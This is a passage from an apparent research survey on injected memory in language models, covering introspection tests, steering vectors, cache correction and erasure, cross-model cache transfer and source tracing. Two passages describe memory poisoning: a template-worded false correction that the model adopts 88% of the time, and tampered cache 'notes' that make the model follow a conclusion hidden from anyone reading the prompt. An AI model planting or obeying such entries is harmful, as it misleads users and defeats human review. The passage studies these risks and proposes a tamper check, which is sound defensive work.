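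The difference between using content and recognising its origin matters for memory systems. A model could correctly answer "doctor" because the fact is in its cache, but have no information about how the fact got there.

### Access, anomaly or a push towards "yes"

Simple controls count against the most mundane explanation, that injections make models more likely to say yes to questions in general. Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions whose answer is no, and in *Latent Introspection* they moved the answers to clear factual questions by less than 0.2 points.

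However, those questions are easy, and answers that a model gives with high confidence are hard to change. In *Latent Introspection*, answers to questions with common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points. Under some prompts, they shifted more than answers to the question about injection did.

Lederman and Mahowald used control questions that were closer to the real test. While injecting a concept into Qwen, they asked it whether a thought had been injected into a different model. At many layers, Qwen answered yes about as often as it did when asked about itself, although it had no evidence about the other model. At one of the better settings, it answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt that it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the same layers, it reported real injections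 more often than it answered yes to any of these controls, so a push towards answering yes explains part of the effect but probably not all of it.

An earlier version of their paper treated the gap between questions about Qwen itself and questions about another model as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its internal states. They have since withdrawn that interpretation. The prompt about the other model was longer, and an equally long prompt about Qwen also reduced detection in the early layers. With a short prompt about another model, the gap often remained but was smaller. They now describe themselves as less confident.

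If there is a real signal, the model may only be responding to something unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that every injected trial in Lindsey's design is also unusual, so the results can't show whether a model detects the injection or just the unusualness. They added a condition in which text in the prompt pushes the model towards a concept, with nothing injected into its hidden states. Four open models often called this an injection, even when explicitly instructed to tell the two apart.

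That comparison matters most here because it tests whether a model can distinguish injected content from content in text, and the model failed quite often. Still, whatever responds to injections seems to respond to some directions much more than others. Random vectors had almost no effect in *Latent Introspection*, and Opus 4.1 reported something only when the random vectors were stronger, and then in just 9 of 100 trials.

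Singh and colleagues also require evidence that a separate process represents the model's own states before they call a correct report introspection. A simple rule could detect many injections without representing those states, by printing "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state's norm grew too large. Lindsey doesn't claim to have shown such a process directly, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that the model can report an intervention.

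*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) notes that fine-tuning can teach models of about 7 billion parameters to detect injections, but that high accuracy may then reflect a learned shortcut. So developers of a memory system could probably train its model to report when a memory is loaded. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the model could trace an individual fact to the memory.

On balance, an anomaly signal and a prompt-dependent bias towards answering "yes" together explain most of these results. The injected concept can also persist in the cache and affect later answers. None of the experiments shows that a model keeps a record of where its content came from.

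### From single concepts to stored facts

In a related experiment, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can tell when it is relying on its training and when on the prompt. They gave models prompts that contradicted a known fact, such as one stating that Rome is the capital of France. They measured how strongly each answer competed inside the model, sorted the cases into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group from worked examples. Success would suggest that the model had some access to the conflict between its training and the prompt.

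Singh and colleagues found that a small classifier could do the same task using only the input embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without access to any of the model's computation. For Llama 3 70B, the classifier was right 50% of the time on one version of the task and 55% on the other, compared with 46% and 54% for the model. For Gemma 3 27B, the classifier scored 57% and 50%, and the model scored 48% and 42%. The models may therefore have been predicting the groups from the names, without access to their own hidden states.

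When the injected memory is a cache computed from text at the start of the prompt, it is equivalent to that text, so the model's report about the source must be the same for both.

Trained caches, soft tokens and adapters could in principle leave a trace that the model can detect. The introspection experiments don't show whether they do, because those experiments inject single concepts at strengths chosen to produce an effect. Developers train memories to work smoothly with the model, which may make them harder for it to notice than a crude vector for "bread".

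To test this directly, researchers would give the model Mark's profession as prompt text, a trained cache, a vector or an adapter, adjusting each until the model could state the profession equally well. They would then ask the model where the information came from. To count as tracking the source, the model would have to give different answers for the different routes, and still identify the source correctly when the prompt mentions Mark but his profession comes only from the memory.

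## Controlling, correcting and inspecting injected memory

Models can't reliably report where their content came from, so whoever runs a memory system has to control it from outside. This control consists of four measurable abilities: setting how strongly a memory affects the answer, limiting its effect to relevant questions, correcting or removing a single item, and tracing an answer to its source. *Cartridges++* offers a router and mixed training data for limiting the effect, and both work fairly well. The other three abilities are less settled.

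### Setting the strength

A sentence in the prompt has no volume control, but software can multiply an injected vector by any number before adding it. *Knowledge Packs* tested this by trying to make models write defensive code, which checks its inputs and handles errors. The method computes caches for 30 pairs of code examples, one careful and one careless, and adds the difference between their values to the cache of a new prompt:

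$$V_{\text{steered}} = V_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(V_{\text{good}} - V_{\text{bad}}), \qquad K_{\text{steered}} = K_{\text{base}}$$

The keys stay unchanged because an earlier attempt that altered both keys and values left only 27% of outputs coherent at strength 1. According to the paper, this happened because rotary encoding rotates each key according to its position. Keys from different positions therefore don't line up when added, even if their contents match. Rotary encoding doesn't rotate values, so they can be added and subtracted.

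Rotation may not be the only reason, since software can undo it before doing the arithmetic. Another possible reason comes from the attention formula. A head's output is a weighted sum of values, so within one layer, doubling the change to the values doubles the change to the output. But adding $\alpha\Delta$ to a key multiplies that entry's weight, before normalisation, by $\exp(\alpha\, q\cdot\Delta/\sqrt{d})$. If $q\cdot\Delta/\sqrt{d}$ is 3, the factor is about 20 when $\alpha = 1$ and about 400 when $\alpha = 2$.

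The table shows the results on 15 coding tasks. The score counts defensive patterns on a scale from 0 to 9.

| Strength | Qwen3-8B, score | Qwen3-8B, valid code | Llama-3.1-8B, score | Llama-3.1-8B, valid code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 100% | 1.47 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.13 | 100% | 2.00 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 1.60 | 100% | 2.47 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.93 | 100% | 2.33 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 20% | 1.93 | 100% |
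| 5 | 0.00 | 27% | 1.33 | 93% |
| Written examples in the prompt | 3.67 | not given | 3.80 | not given |

On both models, the best strength achieved about 43% of the improvement that written examples gave. This figure is a little optimistic because the best strength was chosen on the same 15 tasks used to measure the improvement. The safe range of strengths also differs between models. At strength 3, most of Qwen's code was invalid, while all of Llama's was valid, so users would have to find the range again for each model and probably for each style.

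### Facts and style in one cache

The paper then tested supplying facts and a style together. Qwen3-8B answered 200 HotpotQA bridge questions from a cache of the correct paragraphs, while a vector added to the values in its middle layers pushed it towards formal, detailed answers.

| Facts | Style | Correct | Formality score | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache | None | 72.5% | 0.20 | 35 |
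| Cache | Vector, strength 0.7 | 73.0% | 0.24 | 45 |
| Cache | Vector, strength 1 | 67.0% | 0.25 | 49 |
| Cache | Vector, strength 1.5 | 55.0% | 0.28 | 53 |
| Cache | Vector, strength 2 | 40.5% | 0.32 | 55 |
| Text | None | 73.0% | 0.13 | 11 |
| Text | Written instruction | 77.5% | 0.26 | 48 |

The style vector did not reduce accuracy at strengths up to 0.7, but the written instruction worked better in this test. The instruction produced a formality of 0.26 with 77.5% of answers correct. To reach the same formality, the vector needs a strength between 1 and 1.5, where accuracy is somewhere between 55% and 67%.

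The 77.5% may overstate accuracy with the written instruction, because an answer counts as correct if it contains the right string, and a 48-word answer has more chances to contain it than an 11-word one. The two conditions without a style should have given identical answers, since one used a cache and the other used the same text, but the cache produced answers three times as long. The prompts or their formatting must therefore have differed.

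### Steering compared with prompting

Fifteen coding tasks are a small basis for preferring text, and results from wider tests are more mixed. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, compared written instructions with steering vectors on three models. Their method starts from an average difference between hidden states and filters out directions that vary just as much for other concepts. Without this filtering, a vector for a style can pick up the topic of its examples. When about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics, an unfiltered vector lost 46% of its score and the filtered one lost 12%.

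The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B. AxBench tests whether a model can work a given concept into its answers and is scored from 0 to 2. The other scores run from 0 to 100.

| Method | AxBench concepts | Truthfulness | Personality traits | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 79.5 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Written instruction | 1.03 | 71.9 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Plain difference vector | 0.48 | 84.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
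| Filtered vector | 0.84 | 92.2 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

On Gemma, both vectors beat the instruction on everything except concepts. On the other two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the plain vector never beat the instruction on personality traits and lost to it on emotions. The filtered vector still led on personality traits, by 7.9 points on Llama but only 0.5 on Qwen. The instruction lowered the truthfulness score on Gemma but raised it on Llama, from 51.8 to 58.7. The comparison somewhat favours steering, because the researchers tuned the steering methods separately for each concept, whereas the instruction was a single short sentence.

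Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, offer an explanation for why ordinary steering often loses to prompting. They recorded how an instruction changes the hidden states at each token of an answer, and found a strong effect on some tokens and almost none on others. A steering vector usually pushes equally hard everywhere. They therefore trained a small function of the hidden state to set the strength for each token:

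$$h' = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h\cdot w + b)\,z$$

Here *z* is the steering vector, and *w* and *b* are trained to imitate the instruction's effect. This version compared well with prompting on two of the three benchmarks.

Vectors are worse at supplying facts than at controlling style. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, and prompting the same Llama model scored 87.9. On imitating public figures, which requires knowing things about them, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. The paper concludes that steering struggles to inject knowledge that isn't already active in the context. A strength setting is therefore most useful for style, which text also controls reasonably well.

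### Text is easy to read but hard to adjust

The best argument for injection is that a person can read a retrieved sentence without knowing how much it will influence the answer. Shepard measured this influence by giving Llama-3.1-8B a 6,000-token text with one outdated fact, plus a single sentence correcting it, and asking a question that combined the fact with another. Shepard kept only questions that the model got right from a corrected text and wrong from the outdated one.

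| Form of the correction | How often the model used it |
|---|---|
| New value with a label, not naming the question | 11% |
| Ordinary sentence in prose | about 34% |
| Revised fact alone | 44% |
| Prose that names the question | 93% |
| Template with the question and the new answer | 92% |
| Same template with a false answer | 88% adopted the false answer |

Changing the wording moved the result from 11% to 93%, which few people would have predicted from reading the sentences. Injection didn't help, as no result changed by more than a percentage point when Shepard wrote the same corrections into the cache, with the model processing each one after the original text. The last row points to a risk with both routes, because anyone who can write to the memory can word a false entry so that the model follows it.

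Pasting more updates into the prompt made the model use the correction less often. With the correction and 511 updates about other facts all in the prompt, the model used the correction 9% of the time. When a search step selected a few of the updates, it used the correction 24% of the time. With the best injected version, the rate was 7%.

Retrieved text can also have a volume control if the operator has access to the model's attention. Adding a constant *b* to the score of every token in a passage multiplies the odds of attending to it by $e^b$:

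$$\frac{g'}{1-g'} = e^{b}\,\frac{g}{1-g}$$

With *b* = 2, a passage that had 10% of a head's attention gets 45%. KBLaM makes the same kind of adjustment to its stored facts. Anyone who controls the model's internals can therefore adjust the strength of a memory, whether or not it arrived as text, but someone using a closed model through an interface can only reword the text.

### Correcting a fact inside a cache

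An operator can correct Mark's profession in a text store by editing one sentence, and the next search returns the new version. In a cache, later tokens have already attended to the old version. In one test from *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) used a policy that allowed customers to cancel an order only while its status was "pending". After the model had processed the whole prompt, Li changed the status to "shipped" and recomputed the keys and values of that word alone. The model still allowed the cancellation.

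The reason is that the model had worked out the conclusion while processing the prompt and stored it at later positions, often at punctuation and line breaks. Li calls these stored conclusions "notes". To test whether the notes were just copies of the status, Li kept the status the same and changed one word of the rule, which reversed the correct decision. Transplanting the later positions from this second run reversed the model's decision almost completely. This is good evidence that the cache holds conclusions as well as facts.

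Two repairs worked and took little compute. One appends a line stating the new status. The other recomputes only the changed word but lets the model reason in writing before it decides. On Qwen3-8B, adding this reasoning raised success from 0% to 100%, presumably because the written reasoning refers back to the status. Li's appended line succeeded far more often than Shepard's ordinary corrections, perhaps because Li's decisions depended on one clearly named field, while Shepard's questions required combining two facts among many similar ones.

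A simple lookup is easier to correct. In *Contiguity, Not Importance*, Mao, Mackey and Lin (2026) refreshed the edited words and a few dozen other positions, and found that three models then nearly always gave the new value when asked for it directly. They also tested indirect questions, in which a record gives X the alias A and a table below it lists one value for A and another for B. They changed the alias to B and asked for X's value.

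They measured how far each repair shifted the model's preference from the old answer towards the preference it has after reprocessing the full text, which was about 5,000 tokens long. Recomputing the 32 positions right after the edit recovered 94% to 101% of this shift and was 13 to 21 times faster than full reprocessing. When the table was 250 tokens further down, the same repair recovered 1% to 9%.

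Recomputing only the most important positions didn't solve this. Mao and colleagues identified the eight positions with the largest effect. Recomputing them in place recovered at most 21% of the preference, because each still attended to outdated neighbours. Copying their correct states from a fresh cache recovered over 90%, but an operator has a fresh cache only after reprocessing the whole text, which is what recomputing a few positions is meant to avoid.

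Storing memory in separately processed blocks reduces how much of it must be reprocessed after an edit. Li split a memory of independent facts into 16 blocks, and the model made the same decisions as with full reprocessing. But when one fact referred to another, placing them in different blocks lowered agreement with full reprocessing from 76% to 46%.

### Removing a fact that still has uses

Deletion is harder than correction in one respect, because an outdated record may still be useful for answering other questions. In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models histories in which a later record replaced an earlier one. They either hid the old record from attention or deleted its text and rebuilt the cache. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to questions about the present and the past.

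| Model | Questions about | Full history | Old record hidden | Old record deleted, cache rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | the present | 81.2 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | the past | 88.2 | 74.0 | 33.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | the present | 44.2 | 63.9 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | the past | 85.8 | 80.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | the present | 81.8 | 83.2 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | the past | 97.0 | 82.3 | 41.3 |

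Hiding a record leaves its influence in the later states, which helps with questions about the past but interferes with questions about the present. Deleting the text removes that influence, as it does when an operator deletes a passage from a text store. Text can therefore be deleted more cleanly, but removing a whole record can also remove information that later records depend on. In another test, a record gave a duration of 12 hours, and a later record changed it to 18 and referred back to the first for the unit. When the whole first record was hidden, six of eight models gave fewer complete answers because they used the wrong unit, omitted it or failed to stop. Hiding only the old number kept all 60 answers correct in every model.

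*KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a LoRA adapter to generate new keys and values for the unwanted passage's positions, leaving the rest of the cache unchanged. Training rewards the model for answering as it would without the passage. On a test with two conflicting numbers for the same key, the model almost always ignored the erased one in prompts of up to 32,000 tokens. On long documents with misleading passages, KVEraser beat the other shortcuts but not full reprocessing, which took 2.9 to 4.4 times as long.

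The later states still reflect the erased passage, so KVEraser hides information rather than destroying it. That may be good enough for a misleading search result, but it seems inadequate when a patient wants a diagnosis removed, since a question unlike those in training might still reveal it.

### Trained caches, soft tokens and adapters

If a memory has one entry per fact, as KBLaM's does, the operator can correct a fact by re-encoding its entry. Cartridges, soft tokens and adapters don't store each fact in its own set of numbers, so operators usually correct the source text and make the memory again. This is quick when a trained encoder or generator makes the memory in one pass, but slow for a Cartridge, and it is impossible if nobody kept the text.

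Shepard tried to reduce the compute needed for retraining by starting from the previous Cartridge. He began with one LongHealth patient's record and added thirteen more, one at a time. Replay means mixing training data from the earlier records back in.

| Method | Accuracy after 13 updates | Cost of the last update, compared with training afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 35.0% | none |
| No replay | 37.5% | about 1/15 |
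| Half of the earlier data | 51.8% | about 1/2 |
| All of the earlier data | 52.5% | 6% more |
| Trained afresh | 46.4% | the same |

Without replay, thirteen rounds of training achieved almost nothing. Half replay seems the best trade-off, although the test couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than about 10 points. These updates added new patients but didn't correct old records. Replaying old data would presumably interfere with a correction unless someone first removed the outdated conversations.

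As a stopgap, an operator can leave the memory unchanged and add a correction beside it. In a smaller test on the same records, corrections that named the question raised accuracy on outdated facts by 45 to 65 points, and they worked on Cartridges as well as on ordinary caches.

Editing a model's weights has a further problem when the model serves many users. Li compared the appended line with a LoRA fine-tune and with ROME, a method that rewrites a fact in the weights. All three changed the decision about the shipped order. Both weight edits also made the model refuse to cancel any other customer's pending order, and changed half of a set of unrelated decisions. Li didn't test an adapter loaded only for one request, which would avoid the refusals to other customers.

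### Moving a memory to another model

An operator who switches models can keep a text store as it is, but a cache fits only the model that produced it, because models differ in their number of layers, their attention heads and what their vectors mean, as *CacheBridge* (2026) explains. Even models with the same design produce incompatible caches. In *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment*, Dery, Yahav and colleagues (2026) trained two 200-million-parameter models that differed only in their random starting weights. The first model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, was 3.09 with its own cache and 4.94 with the other model's.

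Translation can fix most of this. A linear map brought the loss back to 3.09, and a larger trained network lowered it to 3.06. The network also carried over trained soft prompts, which worked almost as well as ones trained directly on the receiving model. These models are tiny, though, and the smallest network tested had more parameters than either model.

Later work uses larger models. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (2026) computes a linear map between models of different sizes without gradient descent. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) fits an initial map on 500 prompts, then trains it until the receiving model's predictions from the translated cache match those from its own cache. It translates keys before rotary encoding, and the receiving model then applies its own rotation, which avoids the problem *Knowledge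 Packs* had with keys. Some models also keep a running memory outside the cache. In *LatentPort* (2026), adding this memory to the cache transfer from a 4-billion- to a 9-billion-parameter model improved predictions on all 64 test documents.

For ordinary text, translation saves only the time needed to process the text again. Translation would matter more for a Cartridge, which takes far longer to make. A translated memory needs testing on actual questions, because a model can behave differently even when the numbers in its memory are similar. When Dery and colleagues also trained their translator to reproduce the receiving model's own cache, predictions got worse.

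### Tracing an answer to its source

With retrieved text, the software can record which passages it put in the prompt, and the model can cite them, so a person can check each claim against the cited passage. A citation doesn't prove that the passage produced the answer, because the model may have already learned the fact in training.

Ju and colleagues add this to injected memory by keeping the source outside the vectors. Each Knowledge Capsule is a record of four parts:

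$$C = (S, R, O, I)$$

The subject, relation and object of each fact go into the cache. A fourth element, *I*, identifies the sentence the fact came from, and the system stores it in a separate index. When the system loads a capsule, it can look up the sentence, show it to the user and put it in the prompt. A final filter removes any sentence from the answer that shares too few words with this evidence.

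The system can list the facts it supplied, but not which of them the model used. The identifier also can't reveal a faulty extraction. If the software misread a sentence and stored the wrong relation, the index would still point to the correct sentence while the cache held the error. A stricter way to trace an answer would be to remove one capsule, run the question again and check whether the answer changes. The same test works for a retrieved passage, but with a Cartridge it could only show that the answer depended on the document as a whole.

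### Turning vectors back into text

If the source text is missing, an inspector might try to recover it from the vectors. This is easy for the output row that Prometheus Mind injects, because the row can be matched to a single token. Whole passages are harder. Badger's best decoder recovered only a third of a passage's tokens, and the reconstructions in *When Less is More* could match the wording closely and still change "France" to "Germany". An inspector could miss such an error because the decoded text reads well.

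Asking a model to recite its Cartridge is no safer, because such models readily invent quotations. Even a correct decoding may not reveal what causes the answer. Li found a feature in the hidden states that perfectly distinguished the two possible decisions about an order, but changing that feature alone didn't change the decision.

Keeping the text beside the memory is simpler, as long as the two still agree. Li also replaced the notes in a cache with notes for the opposite conclusion, and the model followed them even though they contradicted the status written in its prompt. A reviewer reading that prompt would have seen nothing wrong. If a cache was computed from text, software can catch such tampering by recomputing the entries from the text and comparing them with those in the cache. A Cartridge's entries never matched any text, so the only check is to compare the model's answers using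 the Cartridge with its answers from the document.
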